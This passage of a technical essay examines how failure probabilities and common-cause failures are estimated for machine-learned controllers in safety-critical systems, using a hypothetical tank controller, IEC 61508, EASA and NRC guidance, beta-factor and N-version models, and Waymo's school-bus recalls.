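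EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, uses the terms "aleatory" and "epistemic" somewhat differently in its Concept Paper on machine learning. It uses "aleatory uncertainty" to mean randomness in the data, from noisy sensors, collection errors or noisy labels. Its "epistemic uncertainty" includes cases where a model has seen too little of its operating domain or the definition of that domain is incomplete. EASA wants any quantitative assessment to account for aleatory uncertainty, and relies on the quality of the development process to address epistemic uncertainty. The tank's gauge always reads about 4% low in nearly boiling water, and averaging many readings would not remove this error as it would remove noise. Temperature is missing from the definition of the domain, so under EASA's division the fault is a matter for the development process.

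### Grading the process without a rate

IEC 61508 grades protection against systematic failures by "systematic capability", on a scale from SC 1 to SC 4. The grade is a measure of confidence that a component's systematic safety integrity meets the requirements of the matching SIL. Developers normally earn it by following the methods the standard prescribes. The standard gives no way to convert the grade into a failure rate.

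According to Schäbe, standards writers introduced these methods so that engineers could neglect systematic failures in comparison with random ones. They compiled the lists of methods from experience, and nobody has proved that the methods are sufficient. The lists also differ between standards. IEC 61508 requires burn-in (running new parts to weed out early failures) at SIL 3 and 4, but the railway and aviation hardware standards that Schäbe checked do not mention it.

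Q(F) is a probabilistic model of systematic failures, and Schäbe's own account of triggers leads to it. He therefore goes too far in claiming that nobody has ever described systematic failures with such models because nobody knows how. He has better reason to doubt that anyone can calculate how much systematic failures change a system's computed failure probability. An analyst can define Q(F) for any fault, but can estimate it only after finding the fault or watching enough demands to see its effects.

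The prescribed methods are poorly suited to learned controllers. *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (Ladkin, 2024) argues that the techniques in IEC 61508 do not handle "black box" software, whose internal workings engineers cannot analyse. Statistical evaluation could in theory replace them, but Ladkin calls it controversial for safety-related software. Bezzecchi and colleagues give the example of structural coverage, which measures how much of a conventional program's structure its tests have exercised. It loses its value for neural networks because every input exercises every neuron to some degree, so a single test can score 100%.

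For the tank, an analyst who follows the standard can conclude that random failures are rare enough for SIL 4 and that the developers used suitable methods. That result leaves out the hot fills, which keep the whole system out of the SIL 4 band. Under the standard's approach, a good hazard analysis should have found the hot water, and the engineers should then have corrected the gauge instead of calculating how often it gives a misleading reading. That is good advice for any fault they find, but it leaves the analyst with no estimate for the faults they miss.

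### One in ten thousand

US nuclear plants have a practical need for software failure probabilities. Chen and colleagues explain that a plant installing digital equipment through a licence amendment has to show that the change does not make a known accident more likely or more severe, create a new kind of accident or reduce the margin of safety. Analysts support that case with a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which combines the probabilities and consequences of accident sequences. The assessment usually uses event trees and fault trees, and every software failure in them needs a probability.

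Current practice is to use a bounding estimate of 1 failure in 10,000 demands. Chen and colleagues at Idaho National Laboratory trace this figure to SIL 4 in IEC 61508. They call it "overly conservative" and want to replace it with estimates for particular software failures, partly to make licensing easier.

The estimate is the worst value that SIL 4 allows, so it is conservative for software that performs at that level. But SIL 4 is a target for a whole safety function, and engineers count only random hardware failures when they calculate whether they have met it. Using the figure for software assumes that good methods keep systematic failures to the same level, an assumption that Schäbe finds unproven.

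In the tank's fault tree, the bounding estimate would give 0.0001 for the network and 0.000003 for random failures, a total of 0.000103. The true pfd is 0.000503, nearly five times higher, so the estimate is not a bound. In a plant that takes in only cold water, the same estimate would be far too pessimistic, because the network never fails there. Including the estimate is still more useful than leaving the network out, because it makes the network the largest contributor to the calculated risk, which gives the analyst a reason to examine it.

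Chen and colleagues offer no measured failure frequency to show that 1 in 10,000 is too high. Their example fault tree, for a car's automatic braking, includes a case in which the controller behaves as programmed but a collision still happens because information about its surroundings is missing or wrong. Analysts could justify a lower number if they had looked for such events and estimated how often the conditions for them arise. The tank example shows that the same search can also raise the number.

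Valiaveedu (2026), in *Operability and Functionality within Advanced Cyber Systems*, suggests estimating the probability from the network's performance. Analysts would divide the inputs of a frozen network into ranges and run it many times in each. They would then represent the chance of failure in each range with a beta distribution, a curve that expresses uncertainty about a proportion, and feed the results into the PRA. The paper's example is a template with temperature ranges and no data. Water temperature would be the right variable for the tank, because the failure share is 0 below about 74 °C and 1 above it. But the tank's network receives only the gauge reading. Ranges of gauge readings would mix hot fills with cold ones, so the table would not show what causes the overflows.

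### Do machine-learning models have failure modes?

SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a joint standard for machine learning in aviation (ARP6983/ED-324). In *Machine learning failure modes and failure rates*, a post to a mailing list of safety engineers, Pai (2023) said that people working on the standard disagreed over whether a machine-learning model has failure modes (distinct ways of failing) or a failure rate, with the same two camps as for conventional software. EASA accepted both ideas for machine-learning models in its draft Concept Paper, which Pai thought contradicted its position that software has neither.

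EASA published the finished Issue 02 in March 2024, and it still allows failure modes to be given probabilities. Applicants should list the ways the machine-learning component can fail. If the safety assessment has to be quantitative, their performance metrics should conservatively estimate the probability of each failure mode. One approach EASA suggests is to measure the model's error on the data at hand and add a margin for the generalisation gap, which is how much worse the model may do on new data. The resulting bound applies to the average error over all inputs and holds for almost all data sets, so it combines a chance over products with a chance over demands. An average can hide a small region where the model always fails, and EASA also advises developers to look for regions with high error. It concedes in a footnote that relating probability in machine learning to safety analysis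 is "challenging" and needs further study.

SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides on the standard's seventh draft, treats a deployed model as software that is either "correct and qualified" or "incorrect and not qualified", and treats only the supporting hardware as random. The slide that says this also equates safety in machine learning with performance at thresholds and the acceptance of errors, and it allows a model to qualify with open problem reports, which are records of unresolved problems. A model with accepted errors acts wrongly on some demands, so the either-or makes better sense as a description of the approval decision than as a repeat of the four-step argument. A yes-or-no decision is compatible with a pfd above zero.

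Pai's contradiction also looks smaller once the analyst specifies which probability is meant. Conventional software and neural networks both have a failure region, and both have a failure rate only relative to the demands placed on them. The practical difference is that a network's developers routinely measure its error over thousands of examples, so they have a figure to start from.

Neither text is final. SAE and EUROCAE aimed to publish their standard in June 2026, but EUROCAE still lists it as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026. EASA has opened consultation on Proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper, which extends the guidance to reinforcement learning. EASA is developing formal rules separately. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that comments on the first proposal for these rules had closed in March and were still awaiting responses.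 Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes regulatory staff at the training company CAE, who read that proposal as requiring applicants to consider both traditional failure modes and hazards specific to AI.

The tank's network would not qualify under the draft standard, because its developers trained it with a reward and the first issue covers only supervised learning, but we can still try the two approaches on it. Under the either-or rule, the network counts as correct until somebody discovers the hot fills. After that, it is either incorrect or qualified with an open problem. The label is the same whether one fill in 2,000 is hot or one in 20, although the plant would flood a hundred times as often at the higher rate.

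EASA's approach can capture that difference if the applicant chooses the right metric. If the applicant counts the test fills in which the gauge passed 8.0 m, the count is zero, and so is the estimated probability from the hot-fill fault, apart from any margin. If the applicant measures the water level directly, on fills drawn from real use, the error rate should be near 1 in 2,000. EASA asks for a metric that reflects the hazard, but an applicant who trusts the gauge will believe that its reading already does.

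## Common-cause failure when every channel runs the same controller

Suppose the tank's developers measure the water itself and find that the network in a single channel gets 1 fill in 2,000 wrong. All three channels run the same network, so they all make this mistake on every hot fill, and the vote removes none of the risk. If the channels made the mistake independently, two of them would make it on the same fill less than once in a million fills.

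*An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) follows US nuclear guidance and defines a common-cause failure as two or more failures that arise when a shared cause and a coupling factor occur together. The cause is the condition that makes a component fail. Analysts call it the root cause once they have traced it back to something they can permanently correct. The coupling factor is what makes that condition affect several components, such as a common design, location, installer or maintenance procedure.

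A software failure needs a latent defect and a condition that triggers it. In the tank, the defect is that the reward is based on the assumption that the water is cold, and the trigger is a hot fill. The coupling factor is that all three channels run the network trained on that reward. Giving each channel its own gauge would not remove the coupling, because all three gauges would be based on the same assumption.

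Designers run cables along separate routes so that one fire can't cut them all, and they send different crews to maintain different channels. These are good defences against couplings in the physical plant, but they don't protect against a mistake in a requirement that every channel has to meet. Researchers on neural networks were slow to take up common-cause failure. *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software* (Zhang and Li, 2019) reviewed 83 papers published between 2011 and 2018 and found none that focused on defence against it. Analysts' models of common-cause failure come from work on pumps, valves and relays.

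### The beta-factor model

The oldest and simplest of these models splits Q, the total probability that one channel fails on a demand, into a shared part, βQ, and an independent part, (1 − β)Q, where β is the beta factor. It assumes that a shared cause always disables every channel.

The tank's vote fails if a shared cause strikes, or if any of the three pairs of channels fails independently, so

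chance that the vote fails ≈ βQ + 3[(1 − β)Q]².

For the tank, a channel fails at random on one demand in 1,000 and wrongly keeps filling on one demand in 2,000. Its total failure probability per demand is 0.001 + 0.0005 = 0.0015, so β is 0.0005/0.0015, or 1/3. The formula gives 0.0005 + 0.000003 = 0.000503, the same figure as the fault tree.

An analyst who did not know about the hot fills would have to take β from another source. A value of 0.05 would look reasonable for this kind of equipment, since Shorthill and colleagues arrived at 0.045 for the hardware of eight identical processors in a reactor's shutdown system. The table compares the results.

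| Assumption | Shared part of a channel's failures | Independent part | Chance that the vote fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random failures only | 0 | 0.001 | 0.000003 |
| β = 1/3, the true value | 0.0005 | 0.001 | 0.000503 |
| β = 0.05, same channel total of 0.0015 | 0.000075 | 0.001425 | 0.000081 |

The hardware value makes the tank look about six times safer than it is, even though the analyst has the right total for each channel. If the analyst also left the hot fills out of the total and applied 0.05 to the random failures alone, the result would be about 0.000053, which is too low by a factor of nearly ten.

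The tank's β also depends on factors unrelated to how similar the channels are. It rises to 0.98 in a plant where one fill in 20 is hot, and falls to zero in a plant that takes in only cold water. If the relays failed a tenth as often, β would rise from 0.33 to 0.83, although the tank would be very slightly safer. So an analyst cannot look up a single β for "three copies of this network" and use it in every plant.

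Extra copies do not help either. With five channels and a majority vote, three would have to fail at random on the same demand, which would happen about once in a hundred million demands. The total probability of failure would still be 0.0005.

### Models with more parameters, and the data behind them

The multiple-Greek-letter model extends the beta-factor model with a parameter for each channel beyond the second, so it can also represent a cause that disables two channels and leaves the third working. With three channels, β is the fraction of a channel's failures whose cause also disables at least one other channel, and γ is the fraction of those shared failures in which all three fail. The probability of losing all three together is βγQ. The probability of losing one particular pair is ½β(1 − γ)Q, with the half because each channel belongs to two pairs. A hot fill always disables all three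 channels, so γ is 1 for the tank and the model reduces to the beta-factor model.

The alpha-factor model counts failure events instead of channel failures. Each αₖ is the fraction of events in which exactly k channels fail. In a million fills, the tank would have about 3,000 events with one failed channel, 500 with three, and only about three in which random failures coincide in two channels. That makes α₁ about 6/7 and α₃ about 1/7. The value of α₃ differs from β because each triple event contains three channel failures, so the 500 hot fills account for 1,500 of the 4,500 channel failures, which is again 1/3.

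Analysts fit these parameters to records of past failures. *The International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project* (Chatri, Azhar and colleagues, 2026) describes how nine countries pool such records from 202 nuclear units, nearly half of the world's total. The database lists how many similar components failed or were degraded in each event. It also gives the observation time and the number of independent failures for each group of components, which the alpha-factor model needs. Analysts then judge how many full failures each event should count as, because a degraded component, such as a pump that ran badly, has only partly failed.

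By March 2026 the database held 2,197 events. All the redundant components failed in 173 of them (8%), and in another 267 at least two failed but some survived. Level-measuring equipment, the component type most similar to the tank's gauge, accounts for 178 events, 10 of them complete failures. Digital control equipment accounts for only 10 events, but 5 of those were complete failures, a much higher share than in the whole database. That share is based on few events and 59 years of observation, compared with more than 200,000 years for all components together, and the project intends to draw qualitative lessons from the digital events for now.

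Chatri and colleagues report that most complete failures come from human actions in design or operation rather than from manufacturing deficiencies. A parameter fitted to past plants therefore already includes some systematic faults, in the proportions found in those plants. This is useful for pumps because next year's pumps will resemble last year's, but a new network with a new reward has no comparable population of past systems. Chatri and colleagues warn that even for pumps, differences in design, regulation and reporting between countries can make the pooled data misleading, and that analysts have to discard records that do not apply.

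### Idaho's model for software

Researchers at Idaho National Laboratory want to replace the flat estimate of 1 software failure in 10,000 demands, and have built a common-cause model that needs no failure records. *An Integrated Framework for Risk Assessment of Safety-related Digital Instrumentation and Control* (Shorthill, Chen and colleagues, 2024) calls the model a hybrid because it keeps the structure of the beta-factor model but obtains the fraction of failures that are common-cause by scoring the quality of a design's defences.

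The analyst begins by sorting software into common-cause component groups, which are sets of components that something could disable together. The 2024 report describes three kinds of coupling. Components are coupled by input if they read the same signal, by design if they run the same or similar code, and by functional requirement if they are required to do the same job, even when different people wrote the code. As an example of different code failing in the same way, the report cites four mathematics programs from different companies, written in different languages, that all gave the same wrong results in 1990.

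One component can belong to several groups. The report's example is a reactor with two safety systems. One shuts the reactor down, and the other starts the cooling and containment systems that limit an accident. Suppose both systems take the same input and they use two software designs between them. A category with N coupling factors contributes 2ᴺ − 1 combinations, so one input, two functions and two designs produce 1 × 3 × 3 = 9 possible groups. Experts may then have to remove the implausible ones. The tank has one kind of input, one design and one function, so its three channels form a single group.

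For each group, the analyst calculates

Q_CCF = φ × Q_CC.

Q_CC is the total probability that a component fails through the attributes that define the group. φ is the fraction of those failures that disable the whole group, and the remaining (1 − φ) × Q_CC counts as independent failures of single components. Methods for finding Q_CC are left to later work. To find φ, the analyst grades the group's defences on seven subfactors from A (weak) to E (strong), looks up a number for each grade, adds the numbers and divides by 100,000. The table shows the weakest, middle and strongest grades. Its last row, which is not from Idaho, applies φ to the tank with Q_CC set to its true value of 0.0005.

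| Subfactor | A | C | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of information and inputs | 23,976 | 759 | 24 |
| Understanding | 7,992 | 253 | 8 |
| Analysis, feedback and awareness | 7,992 | 253 | 8 |
| Human-machine interface | 11,988 | 379 | 12 |
| Safety culture and training | 6,993 | 221 | 7 |
| Control | 4,995 | 158 | 5 |
| Testing | 11,988 | 379 | 12 |
| **φ** | **0.76** | **0.024** | **0.00076** |
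| Resulting chance that the tank's vote fails | 0.00038 | 0.000019 | 0.000007 |

The true chance is 0.000503, so the estimate in every column is too low. With the weakest grades it is too low by about a quarter, which hardly matters in a risk assessment. With middling grades it is too low by a factor of 27, and with the strongest by a factor of 70. Middling grades also imply that only 2.4% of the failures in a group of identical programs are shared, less than the 4.5% that the 2022 paper gave for its processor hardware.

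The history of these numbers partly explains this. In the 1980s, reliability engineers weighted a similar list of subfactors for hardware and chose the scale to keep β within the range found in published hardware studies, with a ceiling of 0.3. For the 2022 paper, Shorthill and colleagues raised the ceiling to 0.999 because they expected shared faults to dominate in redundant software with little diversity. They also put more weight on inputs, diversity and human interaction. Their table had an eighth row, for redundancy and diversity, which added 23,976 points when that defence was weakest. The 2024 table drops this row but keeps the same denominator, so a group of identical programs with no defences cannot score above 0.76. Engineers set the weights by judgement because there are too few common-cause software failures to fit them to.

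### What the fraction should be for a shared requirement

When the fault is in a requirement that all the channels share, φ should be the chance that a demand that defeats one channel through that fault also defeats the others. For the tank, that chance is 1. Good training, careful analysis and a strong safety culture make engineers less likely to write a faulty requirement and more likely to find it before the plant starts up. If the fault remains, all three copies of the network still respond wrongly to a hot fill. Credit for good practice should therefore reduce Q_CC, the chance of failing at all, but the Idaho table uses it to reduce φ.

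This criticism is my own, but its premise comes from the 2024 report. Shorthill and colleagues explain that software does exactly what its code prescribes, so components that share a defect will all fail together. That reasoning points to a φ of 1 when the components also share the trigger.

The choice matters most for teams that do good work. Suppose the tank's developers earn the top grade for everything except inputs, where they get the lowest because all the channels depend on the same kind of reading. Then φ is 0.24, and the vote appears to fail on about 1 demand in 8,000 instead of 1 in 2,000, because the model treats three-quarters of the hot-fill failures as independent and the vote cancels almost all of those.

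Values below 1 can be reasonable, as the shutdown system in the 2022 paper shows. It has four divisions, each with its own sensors and two processors that compare readings with a limit. All eight processors run the same software, but a condition that appears only in one division's signals would trigger a shared defect in that division's two processors and leave the other six working. Shorthill and colleagues gave the group of all eight a software β of 0.429 and each division's pair a β of 0.568. Together these cover 99.7% of a processor's software failures, leaving 0.3% for a processor failing alone. Splitting the probability of a requirement fault this way is correct if the fault depends on conditions that reach only some channels.

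Another case in the same paper is harder to defend. Shorthill and colleagues place the processors that count the divisions' votes in a single group, and state that they all run the same software and receive the same inputs. Yet their results assign 43% of each processor's software failures to that processor alone. Differences in timing, memory contents or maintenance could occasionally cause one copy of a program to fail alone, but they cannot do this to a frozen network without memory as long as its hardware is sound.

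An analyst who applies the Idaho model to a learned controller can avoid the problem by treating requirement faults as a separate group. For that group, φ is 1 unless there is a specific reason why the trigger would reach only some channels, such as separate sensors in separate places. The only unknown for these faults is then Q_CC, which is harder to estimate than φ. The analyst can still use the subfactor scores for faults that depend on differences between installations.

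### What the operating records contain

Operating experience from plants that already run digital controls might supply the number if scores cannot. Liu, Ma and Lane (2026) looked for it in two sets of US records, neither of which concerns learned controllers. The US nuclear regulator sponsored their study, *Reliability Study of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants*.

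The first source is the reports that plant operators must file about safety-significant events. A keyword search of 1,580 reports from 2016 to 2023 found 206 candidates, and a reading of those identified 43 events that involved digital controls. Hardware was at fault in 23 and software in 20. Digital events made up 1.37% of all reports in 2016 and 5.56% in 2023. Over the whole period, they caused 19 unexpected reactor shutdowns, about one in 18 of all such shutdowns.

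An industry database of less serious events yielded 636 more, from 1997 to 2023. Of these, 489 involved hardware and 178 involved software, with 31 counted under both. No cause is known for 88.5% of the hardware events and 61.2% of the software events. Where investigators identified a software cause, it was often programming, configuration or setpoints. The tank's limit of 8.0 m on the gauge would be a setpoint.

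Few of these records include information about common causes. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier Brookhaven National Laboratory study that found 97 relevant digital events in 618 reports from 2005 to 2015 and classed 18 of them as potential or confirmed common-cause failures. The ratio of 18 to 97, about 0.19, is not a sound estimate of β, because some of the 18 are only potential common-cause failures and because operators file these reports when an event is significant, which makes a failure of several channels more likely to appear than a failure of one. The current records also do not consistently show how many devices were in service or how often they had to act. Liu and colleagues conclude that the data can help analysts decide which failures to include in a risk model, but cannot yet support routine estimates of how often digital components fail.

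Liu and colleagues also distinguish internal from external common-cause failures, which analysts tend to group together. In an internal failure, redundant digital channels fail to perform the same function, as the tank's do. In an external one, a single digital failure disturbs several different systems or misleads the operators who would otherwise step in. They advise analysts to write such dependencies into the logic of the risk model where they can, rather than force them all into a parameter designed for redundant hardware. Analysts can do this only for causes they have thought of. For the tank, it means placing an event called "hot fill" directly under the top gate, which needs no β.

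### Assuming the failure: US nuclear policy

To deal with causes that nobody has thought of, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires anyone who wants to install a digital safety system to assume that a common-cause failure will happen and to analyse the consequences. The current version of the rule is the NRC's *Expanded Policy for Staff Review of Applications Involving Digital I&C Systems*, which the Commission approved with changes in 2023 in memorandum SRM-SECY-22-0076.

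The policy has four points. First, applicants must assess whether the plant has enough defence in depth and diversity to cope with digital common-cause failures, in detail that matches the risk. Second, they must analyse each failure they postulate and, third, show that they can reasonably prevent it or limit its effects, or that it is not significant to risk. Fourth, the main control room must have displays and controls, independent of the digital system and different from it, that let operators start the critical safety functions by hand. Applicants may propose another approach to the fourth point if the design is as safe without these displays and controls.

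An applicant can use best-estimate methods to calculate, on realistic assumptions, what would happen if the digital system failed during each accident in the plant's safety analysis. The 2023 policy also allows a risk-informed approach, which uses a probabilistic risk assessment to show how much the failure matters. If the failure is significant to risk and the applicant cannot justify other measures, the plant must have a diverse means of doing the system's job that is unlikely to suffer the same failure. This can be automatic or manual, and it does not have to be safety-grade if its quality is good enough.

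NRC staff apply the policy through a guidance document, Branch Technical Position 7-19. NRC's *Final Revision to Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024) announced Revision 9, published on 1 May 2024 after 35 public comments. The document's full title refers to common-cause failure "due to latent design defects", which is a fair description of the tank's problem.

Under the best-estimate route, the tank's engineers would assume that all three channels fail to stop a fill, for whatever reason, so they would not need to know about hot water. They would then ask what else would keep water off the floor. An overflow pipe would, but an operator watching a level display could do so only if the display did not depend on the same gauge as the channels.

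The risk-informed route is more demanding than it looks because it again requires a numerical estimate of risk. An analyst who used the hardware β of 0.05 would report a failure probability six times too low, and might conclude that the failure was not significant and needed no diverse backup. The policy calls for technical justification in proportion to the risk, but an unknown specification fault distorts the estimate of that risk. For a learned controller whose requirements nobody has tested independently, the deterministic assumption is the safer starting point.

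### From channels to fleets

Copies of a controller can run in many separate machines as well as in one plant. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, runs the same driving software in thousands of driverless taxis, and in the autumn of 2025 those taxis began to pass stopped school buses. US traffic laws require drivers to stay stopped while a school bus shows flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing.

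Waymo explained the behaviour in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. The company said it had designed the software not to hold up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A car would slow or stop for a school bus, determine that it might be in the way of that bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on to clear the path. This existing rule caused trouble only after a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions.

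The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, and Waymo reported that all of them had the defect. The first known case was on 22 September 2025, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then passed it with the stop arm still out. Engineers identified the cause in October, and Waymo corrected the software across the fleet between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the behaviour and no collisions. The corrected software no longer prioritises moving out of the way over staying stopped for a school bus.

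Much of this looks like a specification fault. Two requirements conflicted, and the design ranked them wrongly for a situation that occurs every school day, so a car that judged the traffic well could still have driven on. The prediction software may have contributed by judging too readily that the car was in the way, and the filing does not identify which parts of the system Waymo had trained. But the correction it describes changed the ranking. The fault was in the software before August but had no visible effect until a change to another component triggered it. The ranking rule could therefore have passed tests before that change and still been unsafe.

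The tank's redundant channels all meet the same hot fill at the same moment, whereas the fleet's 3,067 cars meet different buses on different days. The cars do not vote on a shared output, so β does not apply to them. The expected number of accidents across a fleet is the number of copies times the number of demands on each copy times Q(F), so it grows with the number of copies. If 3,000 plants installed the tank's controller and each filled once a week, with the same share of hot fills, the expected total would be about 78 overflows a year, compared with one in 38 years for a single plant.

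Large fleets therefore reveal rare faults quickly, but they also expose the public to them everywhere at once. Waymo found its fault within weeks. Its safety chief said in January 2026 that its cars meet thousands of school buses a week, so 12 citations in about seven weeks suggest that the fault appeared in a very small share of encounters, although police do not cite every violation. A trial with a handful of cars could easily have missed it. The regulator, NHTSA, also found the problem from outside the company and opened its own investigation on 17 October 2025. Its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) cites media reports as the prompt.

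The correction also went to every car, but the violations continued. CBS News reported (*NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses in Texas*, January 2026) that Waymo cars had committed at least two dozen violations in Austin, at least four of them after the update. Waymo said its performance had improved materially and that it was safer around school buses than human drivers.

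At least one of the later cases had a different immediate cause. On the morning of 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up children. According to NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car then sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five vehicles with human drivers also passed the bus. The investigators have not yet determined a probable cause.

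The remote assistant's wrong answer was an individual error that affected one car. But if every car treats an assistant's answer as final, that arrangement is shared, and a common-cause analysis of the fleet has to include the remote assistants, their training and the wording of the questions as possible coupling factors. Correcting the ranking of two rules in the driving software would not change any of these.

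NHTSA reopened the matter in November 2026. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that the agency is examining whether the recall worked in 2,895 vehicles. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency's reason, that "a majority of incidents occurred after" the date of the remedy. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. Incident counts cannot show whether the original fault survived the correction or other faults produce the same behaviour. NHTSA has said it will look for the causes of the later cases.

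Two more Waymo recalls in 2026 concerned behaviour built into its driving software. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that Waymo told the regulator in May that its cars might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads. The July recall is more like the school-bus case. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) records that cars could enter motorway construction zones and drive through them at speed because the software failed to recognise the zone or wrongly gave priority to avoiding other hazards.

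## What diverse controllers and independent monitors gain

Three copies of one network share every fault it learned in training, and 3,000 cars running one release of driving software all have the same faults too. N-version programming avoids identical copies by having separate teams each develop a version, without contact, and letting the versions vote. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) dates the proposal to 1978. N versions cost around N times as much as one, so interest stayed mostly within safety-critical work. Language models have now made programs cheap to write, and people are experimenting with the method again. Once the simulator and reward for a learned controller exist, another version requires one more training run.

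Engineers develop versions separately in the hope that they will fail independently. The versions' failure probabilities would then multiply, as they do for random hardware failures. A company could then build a very reliable system from mediocre versions, which one early proposal suggested buying by mail order from hobbyist programmers.

### Why separate development does not make failures independent

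Some demands are harder than others, and separate teams tend to have trouble with the same ones. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, turned this observation into a theorem. They treated each development as a random draw from the population of all programs that teams might write for a given set of requirements. Let θ(x) be the chance that a program drawn this way fails on demand x. Later authors call θ the difficulty function.

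Take one particular demand x. The two teams worked separately, so the chance that both versions fail on x is θ(x) × θ(x). Nobody knows which demand will come next, so this has to be averaged over the demand profile, which gives E[θ²]. The variance of any quantity is the mean of its square minus the square of its mean. Therefore

chance that both versions fail = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

An analyst who assumed independence would get the term (E[θ])². The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if practically every demand is equally hard. So even versions developed entirely separately fail together more often, on average, than they would if their failures were independent.

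Suppose θ is 0.1 on 1% of demands and 0 on the rest. A single version fails with probability 0.01 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000. If two versions failed independently, they would fail together on 1 in a million demands. The actual probability is E[θ²] = 0.01 × 0.1², or 1 in 10,000, a hundred times higher, because any demand on which one version fails must be among the hard 1%, where the other version fails one time in ten.

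The second version is still worth having here because it removes nine failures in ten, but the benefit can be much smaller. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an invented example with five possible demands, in which one version fails with probability 0.0058 and a pair fails together with probability 0.0037. The second version therefore removes only about a third of the failures. Eckhardt and Lee used a more favourable distribution, in which a single version fails on average twice in 10,000 demands. Five versions with a majority vote then improve on one version by about two orders of magnitude, whereas assuming independence would predict more than five. Getting below one failure in a billion takes 17 versions, instead of the five needed if failures were independent. Eckhardt and Lee had no measurements of θ and chose their distributions for illustration.

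### What a shared specification fault does to θ

For the tank, suppose the hard demands are slow fills of cold water. They make up 1% of all fills, and one in ten newly trained networks stops them too late. Hot fills make up 1 in 2,000, and θ is 1 for them because every team receives the same instruction to fill the tank until the gauge shows 8.0 m. The table gives the chance of an overflow per fill, excluding random hardware failures.

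| Versions | Slow cold fills, if any one version can stop the filling | Slow cold fills, if a majority has to agree | Hot fills, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.0005 |
| 3 | 0.00001 | 0.00028 | 0.0005 |
| 5 | 0.0000001 | 0.000086 | 0.0005 |

With n versions, the hot fills contribute 0.0005 × 1ⁿ, which is 0.0005 for every n. Extra versions remove learning faults but leave the specification fault unchanged. As a company spends more on versions, a larger share of its remaining accidents therefore comes from the specification.

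θ reaches 1 on hot fills only because the operators want full tanks and the reward pays for every extra metre. If the reward had merely forbidden readings above 8.0 m, some teams might have left a margin and stopped at 7.6 m, which is safe even for hot water. Suppose that six teams in ten still filled to the limit, so that θ is 0.6. If any one version can stop the filling, three versions overflow on about 22% of hot fills. If a majority has to agree, they overflow on 65%, and five versions on 68%. Eckhardt and Lee found the same effect in general: wherever θ is above one half, adding versions to a majority vote makes failure more likely. A specification that only permits the wrong action leaves diversity something to work with, whereas one that rewards it does not.

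### Forcing the versions to differ

Instead of leaving the differences to chance, a company can require the teams to work in different ways. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to this case. Method A has its own difficulty function θ_A and method B has θ_B, and the chance that a version from each fails on the same demand is

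E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

A covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative. This happens when the demands that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, and the pair then fails together less often than it would if the failures were independent.

Suppose a tank network trained by imitation has trouble with slow fills, and one trained by reinforcement has trouble with flow surges. Each method has θ = 0.1 on the 1% of fills that give it trouble and 0 elsewhere. If no fill is both slow and surging, the two networks never fail together. If half the fills in each group are also in the other, the networks fail together on a fraction 0.005 × 0.1² of all fills, or 1 in 20,000, which is half the rate for two networks trained by the same method.

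Popov and Littlewood (2004), in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, doubt that the covariance will usually be negative, but point out that the worst case is then Eckhardt and Lee's result. Forcing diversity is therefore reasonable even for a company that cannot predict its benefit. Littlewood, in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, reaches a similar conclusion for redundant hardware whose chance of failure varies with its surroundings. Testing can reduce the gain from diversity. When developers test versions by comparing their outputs, they find the faults that make the versions disagree and miss the shared ones, so the versions become more reliable but also more alike.

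None of this lowers the tank's 0.0005 if the methods differ only in training algorithm, network architecture or programming language, because θ_A and θ_B are both still 1 on hot fills, and so is their product. The methods have to differ in the requirement itself or in the quantity that the controller measures, and in projects that look diverse they often don't. In one N-version experiment, the teams worked from three specifications in three languages, but one person had written all three. *Use of AI/ML to Assess Cyber Vulnerabilities* (de Peralta and Hutton, 2026) warns reactor designers that buying digital devices from different vendors does not guarantee diversity and can hide common causes, because the devices may contain the same components. Two suppliers of learned controllers could likewise have trained them in the same simulator.

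Separating the teams can even make specification faults more likely. Airbus used diverse software in the flight controls of its A320, A330 and A340. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Boeing decided against it for the 777 because using it would have meant restricting communication between software engineers and system engineers. That communication is an important defence against mistakes in the requirements.

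### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

The best-known test of the independence assumption used conventional programs. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, gave one requirements document to students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, and received 27 programs. Each program had to decide from simulated radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each passed a different set of 200 acceptance tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million random test cases and compared the outputs with those of a 28th program, which an earlier project had tested on several million cases.

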